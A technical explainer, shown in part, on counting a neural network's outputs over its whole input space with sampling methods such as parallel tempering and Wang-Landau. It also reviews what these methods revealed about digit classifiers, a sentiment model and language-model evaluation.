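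Liang, Jia and Zhou (2025), in *Enhancing Gradient-based Discrete Sampling via Parallel Tempering*, run several discrete Langevin chains side by side at different temperatures. The hot chains roam widely, and now and then two chains at neighbouring temperatures exchange their inputs. In the standard form of the method, a colder chain at x1 with temperature T1 and a hotter one at x2 with temperature T2 swap with probability

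min(1, exp[(1/T1 - 1/T2)(f(x2) - f(x1))]).

In the four-switch model, a chain at infinite temperature is at all-off one step in 16 on average. If the cold chain is at all-on at that step, the two scores are equal and the swap is certain. The cold chain therefore crosses from all-on to all-off in a few dozen steps instead of 22,000. Liang and colleagues use a modified swap rule, but their printed formula has a maximum where a probability needs a minimum.

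With a hundred switches, the hottest chain would practically never reach the state where all of them are off. Large spaces therefore need chains at intermediate temperatures, and the score must have some slope for those chains to follow. Liang and colleagues use a short trial run to choose temperatures at which all neighbouring pairs of chains swap equally often. They also derive the best number of chains from the sum of the pairs' rejection rates. For a sum of 5, the best number is about nine. Each chain has to run the model at every step.

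Other methods let a single chain jump. The Automatic Cyclical Sampler (Pynadath et al., 2024) alternates between large step sizes to explore and small ones to sample locally. *Slithering Through Gaps* (Mohanty and Zhang, 2026) uses an auxiliary variable, as Rhodes and Gutmann do, but for a different purpose. Its sampler, HiSS, adds random noise to every coordinate of the current input and rounds the result, partly at random, to a valid input. HiSS then accepts or rejects this jump and refines the result with a few discrete Langevin steps, which are loosely tied to the noisy point. The noise follows a logistic distribution, which produces large values more often than a Gaussian does, so long jumps are more common.

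Mohanty and Zhang compared HiSS with Gibbs-with-Gradients, discrete Langevin, the cyclical sampler and a five-temperature version of parallel tempering. HiSS had the lowest error on four binary variables with isolated peaks. In a tour-planning problem with 14 cities, its tours averaged 278 in length, against 337 for parallel tempering and 383 for the cyclical sampler. On a 3 by 3 Ising grid, it again had the lowest error, with a total variation distance of about 0.15 from the true distribution after 2,500 iterations. The sampled and true probabilities of some set of states therefore still differed by about 15 percentage points on a problem with only 512 states, although part of the gap may be sampling noise.

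They argue that parallel tempering fails on isolated peaks because an input with probability zero keeps probability zero at any finite temperature. This is true, but the objection is weaker for samplers that map a network's outputs, because a target of the form exp(f(x)/T) gives every input some probability. The difficulty for these samplers is that the inputs between peaks are extremely improbable, and raising the temperature makes them less so.

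HiSS also has difficulty with large numbers of variables. It adds noise without using the model, and even after tuning, the chain accepts only 13 to 14 per cent of the jumps. If the noise gave every switch an even chance of flipping, four switches would all flip together once in 16 attempts on average, but a hundred would almost never do so. A jump only has to land where the gradient leads towards a peak, since the Langevin steps can climb the rest of the way. But noise on all 784 pixels of a 3 is unlikely to produce anything close to an 8. Mohanty and Zhang acknowledge that the method fails if the landscape around each peak is as rugged as the landscape between peaks.

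## How are sampled inputs turned into counts over the whole input space?

A sampler produces a long list of inputs with their outputs. The chain visits high-scoring inputs far more often than their share of the input space, so a plain histogram of the outputs doesn't match the true output distribution. The sampler's designer sets the strength of this bias and can therefore divide it out afterwards.

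### Dividing out the preference

In the four-switch model at T = 1, settings with three switches on receive 42.0 per cent of the visits and settings with one switch on receive 5.7 per cent, although there are four settings of each kind. The target gives each setting with k switches on the weight e^k, and dividing the visits by this weight restores the true proportions:

| Switches on (k) | Share of visits at T = 1 | Weight e^k | Share divided by weight | Ratio to the first row |
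|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 1 | 0.52% | 1 |
| 1 | 5.7% | 2.72 | 2.09% | 4 |
| 2 | 23.2% | 7.39 | 3.14% | 6 |
| 3 | 42.0% | 20.09 | 2.09% | 4 |
| 4 | 28.6% | 54.60 | 0.52% | 1 |

This is *reweighting*. If H(z) is the number of visits to the output z, then rho(z) is proportional to H(z) exp(-z/T). In logarithms,

S(z) = ln H(z) - z/T + c.

When a bin has some width, it is more accurate to give each sampled input x its own correction, exp(-f(x)/T), and add up the corrections within the bin. For a language model with the target exp(-NLL/T), the correction is exp(NLL/T).

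The constant c is the same for every output, but the visits alone do not determine it. For the switches, the counts must add up to 16, which fixes c. A study that samples only a range of outputs, such as texts with an NLL between 2 and 4, usually has no such total, so its counts are relative. They show that one bin holds a thousand times as many texts as another, but not how many texts either bin holds.

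Reweighting also cannot make up for too few visits. In 1,000 independent draws at T = 1, the all-off setting comes up about five times, give or take two, so its estimated count is easily wrong by 40 per cent. With a hundred switches, the all-on setting has a probability of about 2 × 10^-14 at T = 1. Its bin will almost certainly be empty, and its estimated count will then be zero whatever the weight. In the GPT-2 runs that used temperatures as low as 0.01, a text with an NLL of 2 has e^200 times the weight of a text with an NLL of 4, so a single chain at that temperature can cover only a small part of the NLL range.

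### Running chains at several temperatures

*Parallel tempering*, described in the last section as a way to free stuck chains, is also useful for counting. It runs one chain at each of several temperatures, which covers more of the output range because a hot chain samples the common outputs and a cold chain samples the rare high ones.

Each chain runs an ordinary sampler for a while, with its own target exp(f(x)/T). Then two chains at neighbouring temperatures propose to exchange their current inputs. If the colder chain is at x1 with temperature T1 and the hotter one is at x2 with temperature T2, their joint weight is exp(f(x1)/T1 + f(x2)/T2) before the exchange and exp(f(x2)/T1 + f(x1)/T2) after it. Swapping again undoes the exchange, so the proposal probabilities in the Metropolis-Hastings rule cancel. The acceptance probability is then the ratio of the new weight to the old one, capped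 at 1, which is the swap rule from the last section.

Suppose the chains run at T1 = 0.5 and T2 = 1, and the cold chain has three switches on while the hot one has four. A swap would raise the joint weight from e^10 to e^11, so they always swap, and the cold chain gets the higher-scoring input. If the cold chain has four switches on and the hot one has three, they swap with probability 1/e, or about 0.37. After a swap, each chain keeps its temperature and continues from its new input. The researcher keeps a separate histogram for each temperature.

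As an example of temperature spacing, Miyamoto, Ohzeki and Nishikawa (2026), in *Dynamical Criticality of a Machine-learning-assisted Monte Carlo algorithm*, used parallel tempering to draw reliable samples from a disordered magnet, with temperatures from 1 to 2 in a constant ratio. For magnets with up to 256 spins they ran 16 chains, so neighbouring temperatures differed by about 5 per cent. For 512 spins or more they ran 32 chains, which halved the gap. Larger systems need closer spacing because the average output grows in proportion to the number of spins, while the spread around it grows only with the square root of that number.

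### Joining the histograms

Each temperature gives its own estimate of S(z), with its own unknown constant. Where the histograms from two temperatures overlap, both estimates are of the same curve, so the vertical distance between them is how far to shift one to line it up with the other.

For the four switches, reweighting the visits at T = 1 gives ln 0.232 - 2 = -3.46 for two switches on and -3.87 for three. At T = 0.5, inputs with two switches on receive 6.6 per cent of the visits, which gives ln 0.066 - 4 = -6.72, and the value for three switches on is -7.12. The T = 0.5 curve is about 3.25 below the T = 1 curve at every output, so raising it by 3.25 puts the two on a common scale.

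With real data the distance varies a little from bin to bin, and some bins have many more visits than others. The standard formula uses all the histograms at once:

rho(z) = Σ_i H_i(z) / Σ_i [N_i exp(z/T_i) / Z_i].

Here H_i(z) is the number of visits to z at temperature T_i, N_i is the total number of samples at that temperature, and Z_i is the sum of rho(z) exp(z/T_i) over all z. The numerator is the total number of visits to output z across all chains. The denominator is the number of visits that one input with that output should receive, so the ratio gives the number of such inputs. With 1,000 draws at each of the two temperatures, settings with three switches on receive about 420 + 326 = 746 visits. Each such setting should receive about 105 + 81 = 186, so there are about 746/186, or 4, of them.

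The formula uses the Z_i, which depend on rho, so one starts with a guess for the Z_i, computes rho, uses it to compute new Z_i, and repeats until the values converge.

### What if neighbouring ranges do not overlap?

A hundred switches show what can go wrong. The ranges in this table are roughly what 10,000 independent draws would cover:

| Temperature | Average number of switches on | Outputs covered |
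|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 50 | 32 to 68 |
| 1 | 73 | 57 to 88 |
| 0.5 | 88 | 75 to 98 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 92 to 100 |

With all four temperatures, each range overlaps the next and the pieces join into one curve. If someone runs only the first and last, no chain visits an output between 69 and 91. Each piece still has the right shape, but their relative height is almost unknown. The true difference between S(50) and S(98) is about 58, and sliding one piece up or down by tens of units would fit the data equally well. The formula still returns a number, but it depends largely on the starting guess for the Z_i.

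If two neighbouring temperatures almost never swap, the curve probably has a gap between them. For example, with about 50 switches on in the hot chain and 98 in the cold one, the swap probability is around e^-192, so the two chains never swap.

More temperatures usually close the gap, except where the curve S(z) bends upwards. A chain at temperature T spends most of its time where S(z) + z/T is largest. No temperature puts this maximum inside a stretch where the curve bends upwards, so every chain tends to spend little time on the outputs there. The same thing happens in materials that change state abruptly, as water does when it boils. *An efficient, multiple range random walk algorithm* (Wang and Landau, 2001) reports an example on a 200 by 200 grid whose sites each take one of ten states and tend to match their neighbours. At the temperature where the grid switches between order and disorder,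 the energies in between can be only 9 × 10^-10 times as likely as those on either side. The paper proposes a different kind of target for such cases.

### Wang-Landau sampling

Wang and Landau's idea is to weight each input by one over the number of inputs that share its output:

p(x) ∝ 1/rho(f(x)) = exp(-S(f(x))).

Each of the rho(z) inputs with output z has weight 1/rho(z), so the sampler visits every output equally often. In the four-switch model the weights are 1, 1/4, 1/6, 1/4 and 1, and each number of switches from zero to four comes up a fifth of the time. The histogram is flat whatever the shape of S, so a stretch where S bends upwards is no longer a barrier in itself.

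Of course, these weights require the very counts that the method is supposed to find. Wang and Landau therefore start with an estimate of zero for every bin and correct it during the run. Write S̃ for the current estimate. If the proposal rule is symmetric, the walk moves from an input with output z to one with output z' with probability

min(1, exp(S̃(z) - S̃(z'))).

After every step, including a rejected one, the walk adds a fixed amount, ln f, to S̃ in its current bin. Here f is the update factor, not the model f(x). At first ln f is 1. Each visit to a bin therefore makes the next visit less likely, which pushes the walk towards outputs it has rarely visited.

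The estimate S̃ corrects itself because the walk visits output z in proportion to exp(S(z) - S̃(z)). If S̃ is too low by 1 in some bin, that bin gets e times as many visits as a bin with the right value, and the extra visits raise S̃ there. The process settles when the error is the same in every bin, which makes the histogram of visits flat.

The estimate S̃ doesn't settle while ln f is large, because each visit changes it too much. At the starting value, ln f = 1, a single visit multiplies the estimated count for a bin by e. To decide when to reduce ln f, the walk also keeps a tally H of the visits to each bin. Wang and Landau call this histogram flat when every bin has at least 80 per cent of the average number of visits. Once it is flat, they halve ln f, reset H to zero, keep S̃, and start another round. They stop when ln f falls below about 10^-8, which takes 27 halvings.

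Starting with a small ln f to avoid the rough early rounds is impractical because the walk would take extremely long to reach all energies, as *Determining the density of states for classical statistical models*, the longer account of the method, explains. For the digit classifier in the first section, the estimated S fell by about 2,000 between logits of -55 and -20. Building up that slope over 35 bins takes at least 35,000 updates with ln f = 1, and 35 million with ln f = 0.001.

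The result is again a relative count. For the Ising grid of magnets, Wang and Landau fixed the constant using the fact that exactly two arrangements have the lowest energy, all up and all down. On a 32 by 32 grid, their average error in ln rho was 0.035 per cent. Near its peak, ln rho is about 700, so an error of that size is about 0.25, which makes the count wrong by roughly 28 per cent. This is still very good for a quantity that ranges from 2 to about 10^306, but it can matter when comparing two nearby bins.

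For a 256 by 256 grid, the energies were split into 15 overlapping windows, with a separate walk in each. Each walk gives one piece of the curve, and the pieces are joined by shifting them until they match where they overlap, much as with the temperature histograms. *Exploring Network Structure with the Density of States* (2024) calls this splitting probably the most important way to speed up convergence.

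### Why the error stops shrinking

Under the original schedule, if ln f halves at a steady pace, the later updates soon become too small to correct earlier errors, and running for longer no longer helps. Researchers call this the *saturation of the error*, and *On properties of the Wang--Landau algorithm* (2018) cites a separate theoretical analysis of it.

A rough calculation for 400 bins and rounds of 10,000 steps shows the size of the effect. If one bin's estimate is off by a small amount δ, the walk visits that bin slightly too often or too seldom, which corrects the error by about δ × ln f / 400 per step. After ten halvings, ln f is about 0.001. Its sum over all the remaining steps is 10,000 × (0.001 + 0.0005 + ...), or about 20, however many rounds follow. Dividing by 400 gives 0.05, so the rest of the run removes only about 5 per cent of the error. The histogram can still pass every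 flatness test, because an error of 0.1 in one bin changes its visits by only 10 per cent.

Belardinelli and Pereyra, in *Fast algorithm to calculate density of states*, reduce the updates more slowly, eventually in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time since the start. The usual version begins by halving ln f and switches to 1/t once halving would take ln f below that value, with t counted in steps per bin. In the example, ln f is then 400 divided by the number of steps. The sum of these updates grows without limit, so the run can keep correcting old errors, and a run ten times as long cuts an old error to about a tenth. Random noise in the visits shrinks more slowly, roughly as one over the square root of the run length.

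Wang-Landau sampling can also converge slowly at the start. In an early test, *Transition Matrix Monte Carlo Method* compared it with other ways of getting a flat histogram and found it far less accurate after a million steps. On the larger grids, the walk had apparently not settled by then, and after ten million steps its accuracy was closer to that of one of the other methods. The paper was promoting one of these alternatives, but short runs are also a concern for neural networks, where each step requires running the model.

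### Current practice: counting weights and neurons

Most recent Wang-Landau studies of neural networks count something other than inputs, but they show how people now run the algorithm. Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2025), in *Density of States in Neural Networks*, count how many settings of a network's weights produce each value of the training loss. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, mentioned in the first section, counts weight settings by accuracy instead.

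The networks in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* have between about 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each either -1 or 1. Each proposal typically flips three to nine weights, chosen so that about 40 per cent of proposals are accepted. Four or six walks each cover a window of accuracies, and walks in overlapping windows occasionally exchange their networks, as in parallel tempering. A proposal that leads outside the window is rejected, and the current bin is still updated. The study halves ln f until it reaches 2^-17, about 8 × 10^-6. It then shifts each window's curve by a constant to minimise the squared differences in the overlaps, and averages the curves there. The study also plots four independent runs of one experiment together to show how much the estimates vary.

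Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, use the 1/t form and stop when the update reaches 10^-5. They count subsets of 15 neurons from a layer of 30, which has 15 of each of two types, and measure how much information is lost by keeping only those 15. They run a separate walk for each possible mix of the two types. They know exactly how many subsets each mix allows, so they can turn the relative counts into absolute ones, as the total of 16 did for the switches. For example, seven neurons of the first type and eight of the second give 6,435 × 6,435 subsets, or about 41 million.

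### The Gradient Wang-Landau algorithm

Liu and colleagues tried to count images by their logit on their digit classifier, using Wang-Landau sampling with random pixel changes. After 60 million steps, the walk had covered only logits from about -55 to -53. Random pixel changes to an image of static hardly change its logit, and Wang-Landau's weighting towards rare outputs doesn't help if no proposed image has one.

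Their *Gradient Wang-Landau* algorithm takes its proposals from Gibbs-with-Gradients, which uses a gradient to choose the pixel to change. The target is exp(-S̃(f(x))), so the sampler needs the gradient of -S̃(f(x)) with respect to the pixels. But S̃ is a histogram, which is flat within each bin and jumps at the edges. Liu and colleagues therefore interpolate between the bins to obtain a curve with a usable slope S̃'(z). The chain rule then gives

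∇[-S̃(f(x))] = -S̃'(z) ∇f(x), with z = f(x).

The first factor, -S̃'(z), depends only on the current estimate of the counts. The second, ∇f(x), is the network's ordinary gradient and takes one backward pass to compute. A sampler with a fixed temperature T would use ∇f(x)/T, so -S̃'(z) replaces 1/T and varies with the output. The sampler favours changes to the logit that lower the estimated count, so it tends to move towards rarer outputs.

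With ln f as the update and bins one logit wide, the full procedure is:

1. Set S̃ and the tally H to zero in every bin, and start from a test image.
2. Run the network on the current image x to get z, and compute the slope S̃'(z) from the interpolated curve.
3. Multiply this slope by -∇f(x) to estimate how each possible pixel change would affect the target. Pick a change with probability proportional to the exponential of half its estimated effect, which gives a proposed image x' with output z'.
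4. Accept x' with probability min(1, exp(S̃(z) - S̃(z')) q(x|x')/q(x'|x)).
5. Add ln f to S̃ and 1 to H in the bin of the new image, or of the old one if the proposal failed.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until H is flat. Then halve ln f, reset H, keep S̃, and begin the next round from another test image.

The gradient strongly affects which pixel changes the sampler proposes. A fall of 2,000 in S over 35 logits is an average slope of about -57. At that slope, a change that should raise the logit by 0.1 gets a weight of exp(57 × 0.1/2), or about 17, and one that should lower it by 0.1 gets about 0.06, so the sampler is about 300 times as likely to propose the first. At the start, S̃ is zero everywhere, so the slope is zero and all changes are equally likely. The gradient begins to affect proposals only as visits accumulate. Within two rounds, the algorithm had covered logits from -55 to 18 on the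 same classifier.

The acceptance rule corrects for these lopsided proposals and would give exactly the right frequencies if S̃ were fixed. But S̃ changes after every step, and here that affects the proposals as well as the target. Liu and colleagues note that each of the two methods they combine has a convergence guarantee, but they do not prove that the combination converges. For ordinary Wang-Landau sampling, *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* cites a 2014 proof by Jacob and Ryder that the algorithm passes the flatness test in finite time. The combination also seems likely to converge if the updates shrink slowly enough, because S̃ then hardly changes and the acceptance rule is nearly exact. But this reasoning applies only to very long runs and does not show how good a short run is.

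The published runs were short compared with those in the weight studies. The classifier's histogram comes from the fifth iteration, when ln f was at most 32 times smaller than at the start, compared with about 131,000 times smaller in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. The flatness test was also looser than Wang and Landau's. It required the difference between the fullest and emptiest bins to be smaller than the average number of visits per bin, so a bin with 60 visits could pass when the average was 100. The lack of convergence may explain why Liu and colleagues' estimate of one ratio, e^5500, exceeds the number of possible images.

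The flatness test also cannot detect outputs that the walk has missed. Liu and colleagues set up 400 bins for logits from -300 to 100, a range wide enough for all their networks. A bin that no image can reach stays empty, so the test has to ignore all unvisited bins, including those the walk has not reached yet. A flat histogram therefore shows that the walk moves freely among the outputs it has reached, but not that these are the only outputs or that the sampled images in each bin are typical of that bin.

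Liu and colleagues also sampled a larger network, ResNet-18, in two separate ranges. The first run covered logits from about -220 to -33, where the curve had a sharp cliff, and the second covered -30 to 20. The two ranges share no bin, so the runs alone cannot show how common outputs in one range are relative to those in the other. Liu and colleagues drew no conclusion about these relative counts because the sampler was still converging.

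### The return to parallel tempering

In their later work on language models, the same group mostly describes parallel tempering with histogram reweighting. Liu and colleagues explain in the OmniInput paper that this method is compatible with most samplers for discrete inputs, including those that generate text, because they already use the target exp(f(x)/T). Parallel tempering can turn the output of any of these samplers into counts, so it benefits from every improvement in them. Gradient Wang-Landau instead needs a sampler whose target changes at every step. In *Model-diff*, Liu and colleagues treat the counting as a processing step after ordinary text generation by sampling.

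Parallel tempering has other advantages, although the group doesn't present them as its reasons. Each chain has a fixed target, so the standard convergence theory applies to it. The chains can also run on separate machines and exchange only a few numbers. In Wang-Landau sampling, all updates go into one shared histogram, and the Gradient Wang-Landau paper warns that several walks writing to the same bins produce incorrect counts. Giving each walk its own window avoids this, but the windows then have to be joined.

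An appendix to the OmniInput paper also describes modified gradient proposals, which use the discrete Langevin sampler in place of Gibbs-with-Gradients. In Gradient Wang-Landau, the slope of S̃ usually differs between the current input and the proposed one, so a move and its reversal use different values. The modified proposals replace this slope with a random number, positive or negative, and use the same number in both directions. Larger values give bolder moves. Liu and colleagues report that the modified proposals make sampling more efficient.

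Parallel tempering requires choosing temperatures whose ranges overlap across all the outputs of interest. If S(z) bends upwards somewhere in a language model's range of NLL values, the chains will rarely visit that stretch at any temperature, so the ratio between the counts on either side of it will be poorly estimated.

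## What has sampling shown about classifiers?

The histograms of logits that Liu and colleagues obtained looked quite different from the one they had sketched for a network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s. They expected most logits to be near zero, a tie, because most possible images are static, which is neither digit. Real 0s should add a small bump on the negative side and real 1s a small bump on the positive side.

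### Static that counts as a 0

The most certain result comes from the smallest network, because Liu and colleagues could enumerate all 34 million of its possible inputs instead of relying on a sampler. The network classifies black-and-white images of 5 by 5 pixels with 99.7 per cent test accuracy. Most of the possible images have logits around -5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.7 per cent for the digit 1, so the network usually classifies a random pattern as 0. Images with positive logits tended to have white pixels in the centre, and those with very negative logits had black ones, which is a sensible criterion because a 0 has a hole in the middle.

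The small network for 28 by 28 grey-scale images has two convolutional layers, which detect local patterns across an image. It averages the results over the whole image and computes one logit. Its test accuracy is 97.8 per cent. Its estimated output distribution peaks near -55 and falls steadily from there to 18. The test images have logits between -20 and 12.

The network is therefore more confident that static is a 0 than it is about any real 0. The lowest logit in the test set, -20, gives the digit 1 a probability of about 2 × 10^-9, while a logit of -55 gives it about 10^-24. A handful of random images would show this, so the sampler is needed only for the rarer images with higher logits, the range in which the test digits fall.

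To see what those images look like, Liu and colleagues collected 200 from each five-logit range, taking one every 50,000 pixel changes to reduce the correlation between them. They found no recognisable digit among the hundreds they inspected with strongly positive or strongly negative logits. They also noticed that more of the samples had black backgrounds as the logit rose.

Their explanations are conjectures, and they call for more rigorous experiments. One conjecture is that the network relies heavily on the background. Another is that it classifies static as a 0 because static is closer to the 0s in pixel values. The average distance from static was 0.312 for 0s and 0.324 for 1s, a difference of less than 4 per cent. The difference is in the predicted direction, but it hardly explains such extreme confidence.

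Brightness could explain both observations. A 0 usually has more ink than a 1, which in these images means more bright pixels, and static is far brighter than either. If the network partly measures brightness, static would look like an extreme 0 and a dark image like a 1. A simple test would be to run the network on thick 1s and thin 0s.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the network does not truly understand the structure of digits, but their samples show only that an image can get a high logit without containing a digit. The network may still use shape when a digit is present, since a network that responds to both dark backgrounds and pen strokes would also give high logits to many dark images without a proper 1.

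### The larger network

The ResNet-18, a deeper convolutional network, classified every test image correctly. The first of its two sampling runs covered logits from about -220 to -33 and produced unrecognisable images with no obvious pattern. The second covered logits between -30 and 20 and produced images much like those of the small network, but with broader noisy borders.

Liu and colleagues draw no conclusion in the paper about how the ResNet's outputs are distributed, but in the conference abstract they write that both networks gave most unrecognisable images very negative logits. For the ResNet, the experiments establish only that many such images exist.

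### Turning samples into a score

An early version of the OmniInput paper contains more image experiments. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OMNIINPUT*, asked people to rate the sampled images from 0 (not a 1 at all) to 1 (clearly a 1). The average rating in a bin is r(z). If the network labels everything with a logit of at least λ as a 1, the *precision*, or the share of those labels that are right, is

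precision(λ) = Σ r(z) rho(z) / Σ rho(z), summed over all z ≥ λ.

Suppose three neighbouring bins contain 1,000,000, 1,000 and 1 images, with average ratings of 0.1, 0.6 and 1. The precision is 0.10 if the threshold admits all three bins and 0.60 if it admits only the upper two. Both values almost equal the average rating in the fullest admitted bin. Real counts differ far more between bins than these do, so the precision mostly depends on which admitted bin is fullest, and moderate errors in rho(z) hardly affect it.

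The *recall* is the share of all possible images of a 1 that the network labels as a 1. Nobody knows how many such images exist, but the number is the same for every network, so Liu and colleagues compare networks by the sum of r(z) rho(z) alone. An error in the counts directly affects this comparison.

They applied the method to networks that differed in design and training. A multilayer perceptron is a simpler network that isn't designed to detect local patterns. The energy-based network was trained only on images of 1s, by generating images and comparing them with real ones.

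| Network | Training | Test accuracy | Samples with high logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 0s and 1s | 97.87% | Black backgrounds, no digits |
| Small convolutional | 0s and 1s with added noise | 99.33% | Almost no digits |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0s and 1s | 99.95% | 0s with light and dark reversed |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0s and 1s with added noise | 99.91% | 0s with light and dark reversed |
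| ResNet | 0s and 1s with added noise | 99.95% | Noisy 1s |
| ResNet | Energy-based, 1s only | Not given | Digits, with little variety in the noise |

The noise-trained ResNet did best, with an average rating of 0.90 at a logit of 43. The small convolutional network got a rating of zero at its highest logits, from 9 to 12. The energy-based network had fairly good precision but low recall.

The plain multilayer perceptron came second, with an average rating of 0.73 at a logit of 17, although its samples looked like reversed 0s. A reversed 0 has a bright patch in the middle, which may look enough like a thick 1 to earn a good rating. High precision therefore doesn't guarantee that the network and the raters use the same criterion.

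Liu and colleagues suggest that adding noise during training helps. The evidence is weak because, after the earlier sampling problems, they left out the ResNet trained without noise. The two designs they tested both ways gave similar kinds of samples with and without noise. The good result may come from the noise, the ResNet design or the combination.

The small convolutional network also did poorly on ordinary test sets. It scored 79.4 out of 100 at separating 1s from the images in EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. The multilayer perceptron scored 90.7, the noise-trained ResNet 95.1 and the energy-based one 99.9. Such rankings do change with the test set, as Liu and colleagues object, but the convolutional network also came last when ordinary 0s or pictures of clothing replaced the EMNIST images. A few quick tests would therefore have raised the same suspicion.

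The ratings took modest effort, since the multilayer perceptron's precision-recall curve settled with 40 to 50 rated images per bin. Replacing people with an automatic score worked badly. The Fréchet Inception Distance uses another network's features to measure how far generated images are from real ones, so lower is better. The convolutional network's samples at a logit of 12 contained no digits but scored 346, which is better than the 360 for the noise-trained ResNet's samples at a logit of 43, most of which people recognised as 1s. The network that supplies the features may be just as unreliable on strange images as the one under study.

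### Colour photographs

The same paper reports on a ResNet that separates aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with 93.34 per cent accuracy. Across 299 bins with about 100 samples each, the images at extreme logits seemed to have shapes but showed nothing recognisable. Liu and colleagues conclude that the precision is almost zero. The output distribution had not converged, so the counts are unreliable. But if no bin contains recognisable objects, precision is close to zero whatever the counts.

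The discrete Langevin sampler produced similar-looking images, which the paper presents as proof that both samplers find the same type of input. This conclusion is too strong because both samplers follow the network's gradients and could miss the same regions.

They also sampled versions of the network trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, with 88 per cent accuracy, and on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, with 62 per cent. The output value was the logarithm of the probability for one class, so zero means complete confidence. Outputs near zero were common across the input space, so large numbers of meaningless images get the same outputs as confidently classified photographs. In the two-class digit network, by contrast, images with the same logits as the test digits were rare.

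### Positive words in random text

For text, Liu and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of the BERT language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, which it did with 91 per cent accuracy. They sampled inputs of 66 tokens, the longest in the data set, and of 10 tokens, a typical length. Both counts include two tokens that mark the start and end.

The short inputs with a logit of 7, or 99.9 per cent confidence that the review is positive, include "brave searing vivid nbl restoring uploaded sleeps loyalists". The long ones mix a few words of praise with dozens of unrelated words, and two of the printed examples also contain "sucks" or "shit". Liu and colleagues conclude that the model relies mostly on positive keywords and does not understand grammar, and they put its precision at or near zero.

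The long samples, about 200 in each of 15 bins, are weaker evidence than the same number of independent samples would be. All five printed examples have "dazzling" and "textual" in the same two positions. Independent samples from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens would almost never agree like this by chance, and "textual" expresses no sentiment. The five probably come from a chain that had not yet changed those positions. The short examples don't share words like this.

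As with the digits, the samples show that keywords are enough for a high score when there is no grammar to use. They don't show how the model handles "not good" in a real sentence, which could be tested directly with pairs of reviews that differ only in such a phrase. The near-zero precision also depends on a strict standard. The raters expected an understandable review, so a jumble containing "incredibly refreshing" counts as an error, but a person who could only choose between positive and negative, as the model must, might well call it positive.

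### Does behaviour on noise matter?

Liu and colleagues argue that if a classifier gives digits and junk the same logit, its output can't be trusted without a further check on the input. They argue that this matters for systems in the open world, where nobody knows in advance what will arrive. For example, a self-driving car might meet a pattern designed to look like noise and to interfere with the recognition of a stop sign. A sampler uses the model itself to find inputs, so it can find ones that the makers of a test set didn't think to collect.

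These networks were trained to estimate the probability of each class given an image from the training distribution, and that training doesn't determine what they should do with static. Liu and colleagues accept this and find the poor results understandable in retrospect. They say that to do well on all possible inputs, a classifier must also learn what real images look like, which is the task of a generative model. They speculate that a perfect classifier and a perfect generator would be the same model, since a sampler could produce digits by searching for inputs with high logits.

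This standard is very hard to meet. Suppose a drawing of a 1 stays recognisable when every pixel can take any of 41 neighbouring shades. The drawing then has 41^784, or about e^2911, recognisable versions among e^4347 possible images. If only one image in e^1000 were junk with a positive logit, the junk would outnumber these versions by a factor of about e^436. A network can therefore classify correctly every image that anyone will ever show it and still have a precision of almost zero. The noise-trained ResNet apparently meets the standard at its highest logits, if its samples represent the whole bin.

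In ordinary use, how far a high logit can be trusted depends on how often the network receives junk. If a scanner sends it static once in 10,000 images and a real digit the rest of the time, a logit of 10 almost certainly means the image is a 1, however many other images could have produced that logit. Precision over the input space doesn't reflect this, because it gives every possible image equal weight.

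An attacker needs only one harmful input, so searching for one directly is more useful than counting them with a histogram. Uniform sampling of whole images would also practically never produce a stop sign with an adversarial pattern on it, because the pattern is a small change to an ordinary photograph and the sampler would have to generate the rest of the scene too. The sampling methods would suit this problem better with a smaller input space, such as all possible stickers on one fixed photograph.

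These precision figures are therefore weak evidence of fitness for use. The samples are more useful as a source of hypotheses. The dark backgrounds and the words of praise both suggest shortcuts that a developer could test on realistic inputs. *OmniInput* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the method, describes the input space as internet-scale data, which is closer to what a deployed model might encounter.

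### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Rejecting inputs on which the classifier is unsure, a common safeguard, would fail for the small digit network, which is most confident about static. Rejecting inputs with logits outside the range of the test images, -20 to 12, would catch ordinary static, which has a logit of -55. But the sampler also found unrecognisable images inside that range, so the logit alone can't separate them from digits. The range check wouldn't help much for the networks with 10 and 100 classes either, because they commonly give meaningless images the same outputs as photographs.

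Other networks behave differently. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (2019) tested several detectors on another convolutional network for handwritten digits. With the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of real digits, a check on the network's confidence let through only 3.8 per cent of images of uniform noise. A detector based on one of the network's early layers let through none of the noise and 0.4 per cent of pictures of clothing. A separate detector can therefore reject simple noise. Images that a gradient-based sampler finds with logits like those of real digits are a harder test, since the search can exploit the network's weaknesses. Researchers could run the sampler on the classifier and detector together to look for images that pass the detector and still get a confident label.

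Work on larger vision models mostly tests how well they handle unfamiliar images that still have a right answer. *LAION-C*, a benchmark from 2025, applies six new types of distortion, because models trained on web-scale data may already have seen the older ones. The best models matched or outperformed the best human observers on it. This result doesn't show how the models behave on static, because a distorted photograph still shows an object, unlike most of the images in the input space.

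## How are language models compared by sampling their inputs?

For language models, the output value is the per-token negative log-likelihood (NLL). A good language model should assign a low NLL to text that people might write and a high NLL to gibberish. OmniInput, the method used to score the digit classifiers in the last section, tests this by sampling texts to which a model assigns a low NLL and asking people whether they make sense. Model-diff samples low-NLL texts from each of two models and computes their NLL under the other model.

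### Precision and recall for text

For a single model, OmniInput has five steps:

1. Choose a text length and a range of NLL values, and divide the range into bins 0.1 wide.
2. Run a sampler on the model to collect texts in every bin.
3. Use parallel tempering to estimate rho(z), the relative number of texts in each bin.
4. Ask people to rate some texts from each bin between 0 (completely bad) and 1 (perfectly good). The average rating is r(z).
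5. Multiply r(z) by rho(z) to estimate the number of good texts in each bin, and add up the bins.

The formulas from the last section change direction, because a low NLL now counts as the positive prediction. If the model accepts every text in the range with an NLL of at most λ, then

precision(λ) = Σ r(z) rho(z) / Σ rho(z),

unnormalised recall(λ) = Σ r(z) rho(z),

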